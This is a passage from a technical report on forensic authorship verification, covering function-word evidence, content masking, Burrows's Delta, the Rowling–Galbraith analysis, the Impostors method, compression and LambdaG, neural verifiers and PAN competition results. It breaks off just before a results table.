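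"I then" is about 850 times as frequent in Bentley's statement as in the spoken corpus. That figure rests on only three occurrences, and the corpus mixes many kinds of talk, in which people have less need to set out events in order. The witness statements are a fairer comparison, though they total only 930 words. At the rate in Bentley's statement, "I then" would appear in them about five times, but it never does. This supports Coulthard's conclusion that the police contributed to the wording, though three witnesses are a small sample of the public.

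This mattered because the trial judge had relied on the statement's wording and order. He told the jury that the sentence "I did not know he was going to use the gun", which comes before any shooting in the story, implied that Bentley already knew Craig was armed. If the sentence was an answer to a police question, the officers chose where to put it in the story. In 1998 the Court of Appeal allowed the appeal and criticised the judge's summing-up.

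### The topic problem

Two texts on the same subject, such as two tenants' complaints to their landlord, share words even if different people wrote them. A method that counts all words, or all sequences of characters, may treat this overlap as similarity of style. It may also attribute one person's texts on different subjects to two people.

Wang collects evidence of how large the effect can be. Wegmann and colleagues trained a network to recognise authors on Reddit. Its AUC was 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere on the site, but 0.58, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, when both texts in each of those pairs came from the same conversation. Much of the network's apparent skill had come from differences in topic. When Bischoff and colleagues swapped the fictional worlds that each author wrote about, the accuracy of a classifier based on three-character sequences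 fell from 100 per cent to 44.6 per cent.

Function words reduce the influence of topic but don't remove it. Mikros and Argiri found that topic affected four of the ten frequent function words they tested. They then kept only 22 features that seemed unaffected by topic. A program using these did no better than chance at telling culture from politics, yet it still identified the author 93 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent with the full set. The study had only two authors, but it shows that an analyst can sometimes remove most of the information about topic and keep most of the information about style.

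### Content masking

Content masking removes topic words from the text before any features are counted. The older technique, TextDistortion, keeps a list of the most common words in English and replaces all other words with asterisks. The user has to choose the length of the list, since a short list removes useful style words and a long one leaves topic words in.

POSNoise, which Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, introduced, sorts words by grammar instead of frequency. It keeps function words, contractions, punctuation, common linking phrases such as "of course" and all-purpose verbs such as "get" and "take". It replaces other nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with a symbol for the part of speech. With N for noun and V for verb, the effect is:

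- Before: the cow jumped over the moon
- After: the N V over the N

"The judge leaned over the desk" would give the same result, because masking is meant to keep a sentence's grammar and remove words such as "cow" and "judge."

Halvani and Graner compared POSNoise and TextDistortion using six verification methods on seven collections of texts. POSNoise gave higher accuracy in 34 of the 42 comparisons. TextDistortion's accuracy improved when they lengthened its list of words to keep, but the longer list left words such as "system" and "data" in the masked texts. Some of the improvement probably came from topic, so higher accuracy does not always mean that a method is better at measuring style.

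Masking also destroys evidence of authorship. The symbol V hides whether the writer chose "jumped" or "leapt", and N hides whether they wrote "organisation" or "organization". Kaczynski's brother recognised the phrase "cool-headed logician" in the Unabomber manifesto, and POSNoise would turn it into a string of symbols. An examiner who uses masking should still read the original text for distinctive words, spellings and phrases.

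Masking also leaves some trace of a text's topic. POSNoise keeps pronouns and auxiliary verbs, which Mosteller and Wallace found dangerously dependent on context, so a masked biography of a woman will still be full of "she". *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges that there is no known way to remove a document's content completely while keeping its style.

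Whether masking helps depends on the verification method. *Authorship Verification of Transcribed German-Language Videos* (2026) tests methods with and without POSNoise. On videos about finance, masking raised accuracy from 63 to 87 per cent for LambdaG, the method Nini and colleagues developed from counts of grammatical patterns. A method that relies on text compression gained little and did slightly worse on videos about mathematics. The neural networks as a group lost accuracy. They learn from ordinary sentences, which is why Zeng and Nini leave texts unmasked for neural verifiers.

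### Picking features to suit the answer

An analyst who can choose from a thousand features will almost always find some that support the expected answer. Suppose none of the 1,000 features has anything to do with who wrote Q, and each has a one in twenty chance of producing a striking match with K. About fifty will match, and a report that lists only those fifty will look impressive. An honest analyst can produce such a report simply by remembering the matches better. Cammarota and colleagues note that individual scientists have traditionally chosen which markers to use.

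The usual reply is to fix the features before looking at Q and to test them on texts that played no part in choosing them. In a side study, Mosteller and Wallace used half of the known papers to pick twenty words from a pool of 117, and the other half to test them. In the first half, the two authors' average scores were 6.9 standard deviations apart, where a standard deviation is the typical variation among one man's papers. In the second half, the gap was 4.5. The words they had suspected of depending on topic fell from 1.3 to 0.3 and became almost worthless, while "upon" did slightly better than before. Without the second half, they would have badly overstated the strength of their method.

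The analyst has fewer features to choose with LambdaG, because it scores every function word, punctuation mark and grammatical symbol in Q. The analyst can colour each one by how much it contributed to the result, so a lawyer can see which habits mattered and question them.

Even when the features are fixed, flexibility elsewhere in a method can inflate its reported accuracy. One method for early modern plays measures which function words tend to follow which, and its developers claimed a success rate of 93.6 per cent. When Barber audited the method in 2020 and applied its decision rule strictly, the rate fell to 72.3 per cent.

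A fixed list can also miss a habit peculiar to one writer, which is what a linguist reading closely hopes to find. Grant therefore argues for validating the protocol an analyst follows to answer a given kind of question. Researchers can have several analysts use the same written procedure to pick features from K in many cases where the author is known, then measure how often the procedure leads to the right answer, even though the features differ every time.

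## Comparing texts with classical statistical methods

After counting the chosen features, the analyst needs a method to combine hundreds of small differences into one result. Cammarota and colleagues report that researchers disagree about which statistics to use, just as they disagree about which features to count. Apart from neural networks, most methods measure either how far Q is from other texts or how well a model of someone's writing predicts Q.

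### Burrows's Delta

The literary scholar John Burrows proposed Delta in 2001 because he wanted a measure that could rank many likely authors, while most researchers then compared only two at a time. Delta uses the most frequent words in a collection of texts, which are mostly function words.

Delta converts each word's frequency in a text into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the collection's average. If "of" averages 30 per thousand words, with a standard deviation of 5, a text with 36 per thousand has a z-score of 1.2 for that word. Comparing raw frequencies instead would let "the" dominate the result because it is so common.

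Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring plus and minus signs:

Delta(Q, A) = (|z₁(Q) − z₁(A)| + … + |zₙ(Q) − zₙ(A)|) / n

Here z₁ is the z-score for the first word and n is the number of words. *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* gives this definition. *Outliers or Key Profiles* leaves out the division by n, which makes no difference to the ranking. An invented example with three words and two candidates shows the calculation:

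| Word | Q | A | Gap between Q and A | B | Gap between Q and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| of | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
| but | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| by | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average gap (Delta) | | | 0.27 | | 1.13 |

Q is much closer to A than to B, but A may still be the wrong person. Suppose another writer, C, whom nobody thought to include, scores 1.1, −0.6 and 0.2. C's Delta is 0.10, so C would be a much closer match than A. A Delta of 0.27 also has no fixed meaning, because the averages and standard deviations come from the collection, and adding or removing texts changes every z-score.

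Delta can pick the wrong author even when the true author is among the candidates. A first-person novel has high scores for "I" and "my", so Delta may place it closer to another writer's first-person novel than to its own author's other books. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* leaves open whether researchers should compare only texts with the same point of view, or only writers of the same nationality.

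For years nobody could explain well why such a simple measure worked. Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, found that the information about the author lies more in the pattern of high and low scores across many words than in the size of the deviations. For example, a text scoring 2.4, −1.0 and 0.6 has exactly Q's pattern at twice the strength. Ordinary Delta puts it 0.67 from Q, further than A is. A version that first scales each text's list of scores to the same length treats it as a perfect match, and Evert and colleagues showed that this scaling explains why the newer versions of Delta are more accurate.

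The finding also limits how well an analyst can explain a Delta result. A table can show the gap for each word, but no single row will be convincing, because the evidence is spread thinly over the whole list.

Delta needs long texts because word counts in short ones vary more by chance. At 30 per thousand words, a 500-word text should contain "of" about fifteen times, but chance will often move that number by nearly four in either direction. This shifts the z-score by about 1.5, which is more than Q's score of 1.2. In a 5,000-word text, the typical shift is about 0.5. On these figures, Delta suits novels and long essays but is a poor choice for short texts such as threatening letters.

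### Rowling and Galbraith

In July 2013 the Sunday Times received a tip on Twitter that J. K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a detective novel by the unknown Robert Galbraith. According to PBS's *How Forensic Linguistics Revealed J. K. Rowling's Secret*, the reporter Cal Flyn contacted two experts, including Patrick Juola of Duquesne University, whose tests compared texts in much the same way as Delta.

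In *Rowling and "Galbraith"* (2013), Juola describes comparing the Galbraith novel with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and one novel each by three other British women who write crime fiction: Val McDermid, P. D. James and Ruth Rendell. He cut the Galbraith novel into eleven sections, each of 1,000 lines except the last, and used four kinds of feature to find which of the four novels each section most resembled.

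| Feature | Sections closest to Rowling | Closest to McDermid | Closest to James or Rendell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word lengths | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 most common words | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Runs of four characters | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Pairs of words | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Rowling came first in half of the 44 comparisons. McDermid was clearly ahead of her on runs of four characters, which Juola considered a very accurate marker, so an analyst using only that test would have named the wrong author. Juola's case for Rowling was that she came first or second on every feature, while each of the others did badly on at least one. McDermid, for instance, won no sections on word lengths.

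Juola estimated how often this would happen by luck. If Rowling had not written the book, and the four writers were equally likely to finish in any order, she would be in the top two half the time. The chance of that happening on all four features is one in sixteen. He called the result "suggestive" and said it did not prove she was the author.

One in sixteen is the probability that another novelist would pass all four tests by luck, not the probability that someone else wrote the novel. Among 1,600 other novelists, about a hundred would pass, so the tests could never have picked Rowling out of the whole profession. They were useful because there was already a tip that she was the author. Juola also estimates in *The Rowling Case* (2015) that the true author would pass all four tests about 85 per cent of the time. On his figures, a pass is about fourteen times as probable if Rowling wrote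 the book as if she did not. If the tip alone made it 50 per cent likely that she was the author, the tests raised the probability to about 93 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the four tests are independent, and Juola acknowledges that they may not be, since one mind produces all the features of a text. Later trials of his method on texts with known authors suggest that the assumption overstates the evidence. A strong indication of common authorship multiplied the odds by about 4 in those trials, whereas independent tests would have multiplied them by about 15. Starting from the same even odds, a factor of 4 gives a probability of 80 per cent.

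The other expert, Peter Millican of Oxford University, asked for a second book by each writer. *The Casual Vacancy* was again the closest match, and *Harry Potter and the Deathly Hallows* came second, ahead of all six novels by the other three writers. The *Deathly Hallows* result was useful support for Rowling's authorship, because a children's fantasy otherwise has little in common with a detective story.

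Juola wrote in Scientific American that a complete mismatch could effectively have ruled Rowling out. Instead, the newspaper had enough evidence to ask her agent whether she was the author, and a spokesman confirmed it within a day. The tip had started with a partner at her law firm, who told his wife's best friend. A reader of Juola's account suggested analysing the anonymous tweet as well, but Juola replied that tweets contain too little text.

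In 2015 Juola turned the approach into a general procedure. The analyst collects writing by three to five other authors who match the candidate in period, language, region, genre and gender, and decides in advance how many tests to run. Anyone who falls outside the top two on any test is eliminated. If only the candidate remains, the analyst treats authorship as "confirmed", a much stronger word than Juola had used about Rowling. The result depends on the cut-off, as Rowling would have failed a rule that required first place on every feature.

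If an outsider ranks first, this counts against the candidate but does not show that the outsider wrote Q. Juola cites the example of Dorian Nakamoto, whom Newsweek named in 2014 as the inventor of Bitcoin. An analysis found that another man, Neal King, matched the inventor's writings more closely than Nakamoto did on every test. This weakened the case that Nakamoto was the inventor, but it was little evidence that King was, since the comparison left out billions of other people.

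### The Impostors method

With only three outsiders, a candidate can easily come first by luck. The Impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014, uses many more and repeats the comparison with different features each time. The outsiders are called impostors, although they are just other people's texts. The method works as follows:

1. Collect a set of impostor texts, ideally in the same genre as Q and K.
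2. Count the most frequent runs of four characters in all the texts.
3. Pick some of these runs at random and ignore the rest.
4. Use the selected runs to measure how similar Q is to K and to each impostor.
5. Record a win if K is more similar to Q than every impostor is.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, for example a hundred times, with a new random selection each time.
7. Report the share of rounds that K won.

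The usual measure of similarity takes the smaller of the two texts' values for each feature, adds these up, and divides by the sum of the larger values. If Q has values of 4, 1 and 3 for three features and K has 3, 2 and 3, their similarity is (3 + 1 + 3) / (4 + 2 + 3), or 0.78. An impostor with values of 1, 4 and 3 has a similarity to Q of only 0.45, so Q is closer to K in that comparison.

Selecting features at random tests whether the similarity depends on only a few of them. If Q and K resemble each other only because both mention a boiler, K will tend to lose the rounds that leave out most of the runs from "boiler". A person's writing habits affect hundreds of runs, so the true author's text should keep winning whichever runs the program selects.

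Suppose K wins 83 rounds out of 100 against fifty impostors. If K were no more like Q than the impostors were, it would win about two. A score of 0.83 is much higher than this baseline, but it does not mean there is an 83 per cent chance that the candidate wrote Q. The analyst still needs cases with known answers to learn how often pairs of texts by different authors score that high.

Koppel and Winter got good results with texts as short as 500 words. They also found that about 200 impostors gathered through web searches could make up for not matching the genre, although fewer were enough when the genre did match. Halvani's 2021 tests, reported by Nini and colleagues, give reason not to rely on this. On chat logs, the method was 92 per cent accurate when the impostors were also chat logs, but only 74 per cent accurate with blogs and 54 per cent, barely better than guessing, with business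 emails or academic articles. When no impostor resembles a chat log, K can be the closest match simply because it is one.

Because the method chooses features at random, two runs on the same texts can give different scores. An examiner should average several runs and record the settings so that an opposing expert can repeat them. The method is also slow. Its score shows how often K was a closer match than the impostors, but the reasons are hard to find among thousands of word fragments.

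### Unmasking and compression

The Impostors method grew out of unmasking, a technique (unrelated to content masking) that Koppel and Schler introduced in 2004. In unmasking, the analyst cuts Q and K into many chunks and trains a simple program to tell chunks of Q from chunks of K by their most frequent words. The analyst then deletes the words that helped the program most, trains it again, and repeats these two steps.

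How fast the program's accuracy falls indicates whether Q and K share an author. Two novels by the same person may differ in a few obvious ways, for instance because one has a heroine and uses "she" often while the other has a hero. Once those few words are removed, the program has little left to tell the novels apart, and its accuracy falls quickly. Texts by different authors differ in many more ways, so accuracy falls slowly.

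The reader gets an easily understood graph of falling accuracy and the list of deleted words. But the program needs many chunks to learn from, so the original technique works only on book-length texts. Bevendorff and colleagues adapted it in 2019 for texts of about four printed pages, which is still longer than most texts in criminal cases.

Compression methods use the kind of software that makes files smaller. Such software saves space by exploiting patterns that it has already met, so if Q and K share many patterns, compressing them together saves more space than compressing them separately. The best known of these methods, COAV, which Halvani and colleagues developed, turns the saving into a distance:

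distance = 1 − (size of Q + size of K − size of both together) / √(size of Q × size of K)

All sizes are for the compressed files. If Q and K each shrink to 1,000 bytes and together shrink to 1,800, the saving is 200 bytes and the distance is 0.8. If the joint file were 1,900 bytes, the distance would be 0.9. The analyst learns from training cases which distances are small enough to suggest a single author.

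COAV gives the same answer every time, runs quickly and needs no impostor texts. It can also colour the character sequences that contributed most to the result, so a reader can inspect them. But compression exploits any repetition, including names and technical terms, so the texts usually need content masking first. The software also finds few patterns to reuse in short texts.

### What data each method needs

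Researchers classify verification methods by the texts each method needs, besides Q and K, to reach a decision. These requirements affect what an examiner must collect and what an opposing expert is likely to challenge.

| Type | Extra texts needed | How the method decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unary | None | Q must be similar enough to the candidate's own texts | Checking whether Q differs from K's texts more than they differ from one another |
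| Binary-intrinsic | Pairs of texts known to share an author, and pairs known not to | The pair Q and K must look more like the same-author pairs | COAV, unmasking |
| Binary-extrinsic | Texts by other writers | Q must fit K better than it fits the other writers | Impostors, LambdaG |

Unary methods are attractive when comparable texts are hard to find, but they need enough of the candidate's writing to show how much it varies. Barlow and colleagues point out that these methods cannot produce a likelihood ratio because they use no data on how other people write.

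Binary-intrinsic methods depend on their training pairs and can learn misleading patterns from them. One such method subtracts the feature counts of K from those of Q and trains a classifier on the differences. In tests by Nini and colleagues, it was 93.9 per cent accurate on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and 50.8 per cent accurate on Yelp reviews, which is about chance. In the Stack Exchange collection, every same-author pair came from two different forums and every different-author pair came from a single forum, a pattern that no real case would follow. The classifier may have learned, at least in part, to treat a difference in forum as a sign of a shared author.

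Binary-extrinsic methods avoid this problem, but they require suitable texts by other authors, which are difficult to choose. Calibration usually requires training pairs as well, so an analyst who uses the Impostors method may have to justify two sets of comparison texts.

### How LambdaG works

LambdaG measures how well a model of the candidate's grammar predicts Q, compared with models of other people's grammar. The analyst first masks Q, K and the reference texts with POSNoise and splits them into sentences. The symbols that replace topic words count as tokens, as do the remaining function words and punctuation marks.

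The program next builds a language model from K by counting which tokens follow which, looking back at most nine tokens within the same sentence. To build a comparison model, it picks sentences at random from the reference texts and counts them in the same way. It picks as many sentences as there are in K, because a model trained on more text would tend to predict Q better no matter who wrote it. The program repeats the sampling many times, since a single sample may be unusual. Nini and colleagues used a hundred comparison models and found that about thirty would have been enough.

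Finally, the program goes through Q token by token and compares the predictions:

λ(Q) = sum over all tokens t in Q of: (1/r) × [log(P(t | K) / P(t | R₁)) + … + log(P(t | K) / P(t | Rᵣ))]

P(t | K) is the probability that K's model assigns to token t, given the tokens before it. R₁ to Rᵣ are the r reference models.

Suppose Q contains the masked sentence "The N V over the N". After "The N V", K's model gives "over" a probability of 0.20, and every reference model gives it 0.05. The ratio is 4, so the token adds the base-10 logarithm of 4, or 0.60, to the score. If the next token, "the", has a probability of 0.30 under K's model and 0.40 under the reference models, it contributes −0.12. Together they contribute 0.48, which means the pair is about three times as probable under K's model as under the reference models.

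The reference models normally give a word different probabilities, and the program averages the logarithms of the ratios. If half the models gave "over" a probability of 0.10 and half gave it 0.025, the contribution would still be 0.60, whereas averaging the probabilities first would give 0.51. An expert checking someone else's calculation has to know which method was used.

LambdaG also gives a small probability to sequences that never occur in K, since a single zero would outweigh all the other evidence. It does this with a standard method called Kneser-Ney smoothing. If "The N V" occurs ten times in K, followed by "the" five times, "over" three times and "a" twice, the program subtracts 0.75 from each count. This frees 2.25 out of ten, or 22.5 per cent of the probability, which the program shares out according to what follows the shorter sequence "N V". If "under" has a 4 per cent chance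 after "N V", its probability after "The N V" becomes 0.9 per cent instead of zero.

LambdaG is closely related to compression. A good compressor gives shorter codes to more probable tokens, so a token with a probability of 0.20 takes about 2.3 bits to store and one with a probability of 0.05 takes about 4.3. If K's model predicts Q better than the reference models do, it could therefore store Q in less space, and vice versa. Unlike COAV, LambdaG also measures how well models of other people's writing predict Q, so it accounts for how common a shared habit is.

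### Reading a LambdaG result

Because the total is a sum, the analyst can trace it back to particular tokens. In one scientific paper, Nini and colleagues used the colouring to find the pattern "is J enough to be B V", where J is an adjective and B an adverb, as in "is large enough to be easily seen". No other author in the collection used it. In a chat log, the program highlighted "she didn't", which looks ordinary. The word "she" appeared 417 times in the collection, but only two other people wrote "she didn't", and neither began a message with it.

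The program uses colour to mark important tokens, but the analyst has to search the texts to find out which longer pattern makes a token important and who else uses that pattern. The examples found this way help a court understand the score, but they are not extra evidence, because the score already includes them. The raw score usually overstates the strength of the evidence, so the analyst has to adjust it before reporting a likelihood ratio.

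LambdaG depends less on a perfect reference population than the Impostors method does. As an extreme test, Nini and colleagues used academic papers as the reference texts for chat logs. Accuracy fell from 95.5 to 68.5 per cent, still well above chance. They suggest that the reference texts mainly serve to discount sequences everyone uses, such as "of the". Masking raised accuracy on all twelve of their collections, by 0.5 to 8 percentage points.

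### How accuracy varies with length and genre

Nini and colleagues tested the Impostors method, COAV and LambdaG on the same masked texts. In each collection half the pairs had the same author, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Lengths are average token counts before masking.

| Texts | Length of K | Length of Q | Impostors | COAV | LambdaG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 139 | 167 | 65.0% | 63.8% | 76.5% |
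| Chat logs | 592 | 754 | 92.0% | 90.1% | 95.5% |
| Enron emails | 763 | 882 | 82.3% | 75.0% | 90.6% |
| Scientific papers | 1,479 | 2,492 | 77.5% | 75.0% | 78.2% |
| Stack Exchange posts | 2,306 | 2,114 | 68.9% | 56.1% | 87.3% |

The Yelp figures show how hard it is to verify a text of about 150 words. LambdaG does best but is still wrong in nearly a quarter of cases, and criminal texts are often not much longer. Barlow and colleagues have since run LambdaG on texts as short as 100 tokens, but a score at that length is not necessarily informative.

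Some of the gaps between methods are less certain than they look. LambdaG's lead over the Impostors method on the Enron test amounts to only about eight of 96 pairs. The Stack Exchange result is more informative, because a method that confuses forum with author will tend to get those pairs backwards. COAV did little better than guessing on them, even with masked texts.

All three methods did far better on the chat logs than on the scientific papers, even though the chat logs were less than half as long. People abbreviate and punctuate chats however they like, while academic writing leaves less room for personal habits. Each researcher's two papers were also about fifteen years apart on average. An examiner with two long formal reports from different decades should therefore expect more errors than one with a few pages of recent chat messages.

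## Comparing texts with trained neural networks

Classical methods measure features that people choose in advance, such as common words or runs of characters, while a neural verifier learns its own from a large collection of texts with known authors. An examiner can then measure the distance between the verifier's embeddings of Q and K.

### How training works

Most neural verifiers are Siamese networks, which use the same encoder to convert both texts into embeddings. If Q and K went through different encoders, the distance between their embeddings might come from differences in the encoders rather than in the writing.

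The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives 24, and dividing by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors, 5 × 5, gives 0.96. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which contain hundreds of numbers.

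Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, trained a verifier in roughly these steps:

1. Start with a network that has already learned to predict missing words in ordinary text.
2. Pick a batch of authors at random, and two texts by each.
3. Begin each text at a random word, so that the network rarely sees the same passage twice.
4. Encode every text separately and calculate the similarity of every pair in the batch.
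5. Calculate the loss, a number that is high when texts by different people are close together or texts by the same person are far apart.
6. Adjust the encoder's numbers slightly to lower the loss, then repeat with a new batch.
7. After training, choose the similarity threshold that works best on pairs by authors who took no part in it.

The simplest loss uses one pair of texts at a time. For two texts by the same author, it is the distance between their embeddings, so training moves the embeddings closer together. For two texts by different authors, it is a fixed margin minus the distance, or zero if the distance is greater than the margin. With a margin of 2, a different-author pair at a distance of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and a pair at 2.3 adds nothing.

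Kirby's loss compares each text with the whole batch at once:

loss = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + sum of e^(s⁻/τ) over all texts by other authors) ]

Here s⁺ is the text's similarity to the other text by the same author, and each s⁻ is its similarity to a text by someone else. The temperature τ controls how much the most similar texts by other authors count. Suppose s⁺ is 0.8, two other writers' texts score 0.6 and 0.2, and τ is 0.1. The loss is 0.13, almost all of it from the text at 0.6. If training lowers that score to 0.3, the loss falls to 0.009. Training therefore mostly separates the writers that are hardest to tell apart.

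A more obvious way to train a verifier is to feed both texts in together and train the network to predict, yes or no, whether they have the same author. Kirby tested both approaches on fan fiction with five encoders, and the batch approach did better with all five. The largest encoder got 91.3 per cent of the test pairs right with the batch approach, against 70.3 per cent with yes-or-no training. The batch approach still did better when Kirby halved the amount of text it could use. The random starting points in step 3 also mattered. Without them, one small encoder's accuracy on authors not in its training data fell from 86 to 68 per cent, because it had started to memorise its training texts.

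### Boenninghoff's systems, LUAR and STAR

Boenninghoff and colleagues built the best-known early Siamese verifiers. According to Nini and colleagues, their first network, published in 2019, made half as many errors as the Impostors method but needed a large and well-organised collection of comparison texts. Its successor, AdHominem, combines characters into words, words into sentences and sentences into a document, giving some parts more weight than others. It outputs a measure of how similar the two documents are.

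The team entered a version of this design in the 2020 PAN competition. They trained it on pairs of amateur stories, which they reshuffled into new pairs on every pass through the data, according to *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2020). A final statistical layer turned the comparison into a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the two embeddings are if one person wrote both texts to how probable they are if two people did. The 2021 version, O2D2, added a detector for pairs unlike any in the training data, so that it could decline to answer.

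In 2021, Rivera-Soto and colleagues introduced LUAR, a model meant to work on any kind of text without retraining. The version that Nini and colleagues tested was trained on more than 300 million Reddit comments by a million users. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, to relate each word in a passage to the others. LUAR divides a document into 16 equal segments, takes 32 consecutive tokens from a random place in each, and combines them into an embedding of 512 numbers. It therefore uses at most 512 tokens, however long the document is. Because the tokens are chosen at random, scoring the same texts twice can give different results.

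STAR, a transformer published in 2024, learns in a similar way, and its developers tested it on social media posts on various topics. Zeng and Nini chose it for their experiments because its training favours an author's lasting habits over shared vocabulary.

LUAR and STAR both compare a pair of texts by cosine similarity. Like an Impostors score, this similarity is not the probability that the same person wrote both texts. Barlow and colleagues point out that such scores are useful only for ranking comparisons against one another until they are calibrated.

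### The PAN competitions from 2020 to 2023

The PAN organisers wanted to attract neural systems, so in 2020 they supplied far more data than before. They used fan fiction, amateur stories set in the world of an existing book, film or series (a fandom). Each text was about 21,000 characters long, or roughly 4,000 words, and the large training set had 276,000 pairs. Same-author pairs always combined two fandoms, so a verifier had to recognise the same writer in both.

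Ten teams submitted thirteen systems. The organisers ranked them by the average of four measures, including AUC, each running from 0 to 1. Boenninghoff's team won with 0.935, ahead of a system by Weerasinghe and Greenstadt that used counted features and scored 0.902. A simple baseline that compared runs of four characters scored 0.747. More training data helped the winning system, which scored only 0.897 when trained on a smaller set of 53,000 pairs. One transformer scored 0.963 on pairs its developers had held back from training, but only 0.685 in the official test. Developers' own tests can evidently overstate performance by a wide margin, even on texts from the same website.

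All the authors and fandoms in the 2020 test had also appeared in the training data. The organisers removed this overlap in 2021, which should have made the task much harder, but the AUC of Boenninghoff's system rose from 0.969 to 0.987. Either fan fiction writers keep their habits when they change fandoms, or something in the data was helping the networks. Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues favoured the first explanation in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022* (2022) but could not rule out the second.

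The 2022 task was closer to casework. It used essays, emails, text messages and business memos by 112 native English speakers aged 18 to 22, and each pair combined two different types of text. The organisers replaced names and places with neutral tags. Nearly every team used a neural network, but the best submission had an AUC of only 0.598, where guessing would score 0.5.

The simple baseline of character runs came first overall, with 0.600 against 0.587 for the best submission. This ranking means less than it appears to, though researchers have cited it as a sign that the field had stalled. The baseline answered "same author" for 9,199 of the 10,478 pairs and "different author" for 17. It scored 0.669 on F1, which combines the share of "same author" answers that are right with the share of same-author pairs the system finds. Always answering "same" scores 0.667 when half the pairs share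 an author. On another measure the baseline scored 0.749, and giving every pair a probability of 0.5 scores 0.75. The baseline's AUC, which measures how well a system ranks pairs, was 0.546, lower than the best submission's, and neither system would be useful to an examiner.

Several things changed at once between 2021 and 2022, so the drop has no single cause. The text messages were only about 600 characters long, and the organisers name length as a crucial factor. But pairs of essays and emails, which were much longer, were no easier than pairs of emails and text messages (the best AUCs were 0.588 and 0.613). The change in the kind of writing probably mattered more than length, as did the smaller training set, which covered 56 people instead of many thousands. A student writes differently to a lecturer than to a sister, and 56 students are too few for a network to learn which habits stay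 the same.

PAN's organisers included spoken language for the first time in 2023. *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) describes pairs of texts drawn from essays, emails, interviews and transcribed speech.

Many researchers still report results on the 2021 fan fiction. Kirby's best network reached 98.4 per cent accuracy on it, mainly because it processed 4,096 tokens per text, which covers nearly the whole story. With 512 tokens, the same encoder was 92.6 per cent accurate. Few disputed emails or threatening letters are anywhere near 4,096 tokens long.

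### When the network recognises the subject

Test designers usually put different topics in the training and test data to try to stop verifiers from relying on topic. Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024), in *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, argue that topics with different labels can be almost the same. When they divided fan fiction at random by fandom, *X-Men: Evolution* ended up in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* in the test data. They call this topic leakage. The test then appears to measure how well a method handles new topics, even though many of the topics are not new.

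To measure the problem, they built a program that ignores grammatical words and uses only words such as "dogs", "running" and "garden", so it should fail when the subject changes. On the random divisions, its AUC was 0.961. They then selected 70 fandoms that were as unlike one another as possible, as measured by embeddings, and the program's AUC fell only to 0.950.

A program with no access to grammar should not do this well on a test of style. Some leakage may have remained after the selection, since *Naruto* and *Inuyasha*, both Japanese adventure series, still fell on opposite sides of one division. Or individual writers may habitually favor certain nouns and verbs. In either case, a high score on fan fiction does not show that a network has learned grammar, punctuation or anything else that would carry over to a ransom note.

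The same experiment showed that the neural systems need a lot of data. The training sets had about 42,000 pairs, less than a sixth of the large PAN set. O2D2, which had won in 2021, came last on every division, with an average AUC of 0.904. LUAR's AUC was 0.964, the same as that of simple character runs, but it did worse than they did on yes-or-no decisions.

Developers can also design the training so that relying on topic leads to the wrong answer. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) did this with Reddit conversations in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, choosing texts in threes, as *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes. Suppose one user posts in a thread about mortgages and in another about football, and a second user also posts in the mortgage thread. The network has to place the first user's two posts closer together than the two mortgage posts, and recognising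 the shared topic only makes that harder. Networks trained this way separated style from content better than networks trained with no control for topic, or with control only for the general area of discussion.

Removing topic from a comparison may leave fairly superficial writing habits. *Distinguishing Fictional Voices* (2024) reports that the Reddit network's embeddings mostly captured punctuation, capital letters and the spelling of contractions. Autocorrect, a copy editor or a careful impersonator can change all of these. The paper's hypothesis was therefore that the network would struggle with dialogue in published novels, where every character's contractions have an apostrophe.

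Another approach is to hide content words during training. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* tried this with LUAR's design, replacing all nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, nearly half of the training text, with a single symbol. In tests on ordinary texts, the network had to find other writing by the same person in a large collection. It did only slightly worse than a network trained on every word, and in some tests it did better. LUAR can therefore learn a good deal from style alone, although the ordinary version may still rely on topic where that is easier. The networks trained on fan fiction did poorly on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, probably because the stories were fewer and covered a narrower range of subjects.

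An examiner can run a similar check before relying on a network. The test pairs should include texts by one person on different subjects and texts by different people on the same subject. *Can Authorship Attribution Models Distinguish Speakers in Speech Transcripts?* (2023) does this with transcribed speech, using three levels of difficulty that differ in how much the topic helps. If the network's performance falls sharply at the hardest level, its score in the case may depend on the topics of Q and K.

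### Twelve collections, two networks and LambdaG

The broadest direct comparison of neural and classical verifiers comes from Nini and colleagues' test of LambdaG, which compares how well models of different people's grammar predict Q. It includes the neural verifiers AdHominem and LUAR and uses twelve collections of English texts, with 10,904 test pairs in all. No writer appears in both the training and the test data. Training either network from scratch would have taken far more data, so the researchers fine-tuned the existing versions on their own training pairs, once with texts masked by POSNoise and once with the original wording.

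LambdaG had the highest accuracy on seven of the twelve collections. LUAR had the highest on four, but only when it was given the original words. Neither LambdaG nor a neural system came first on the remaining collection. The table shows a selection of the results.

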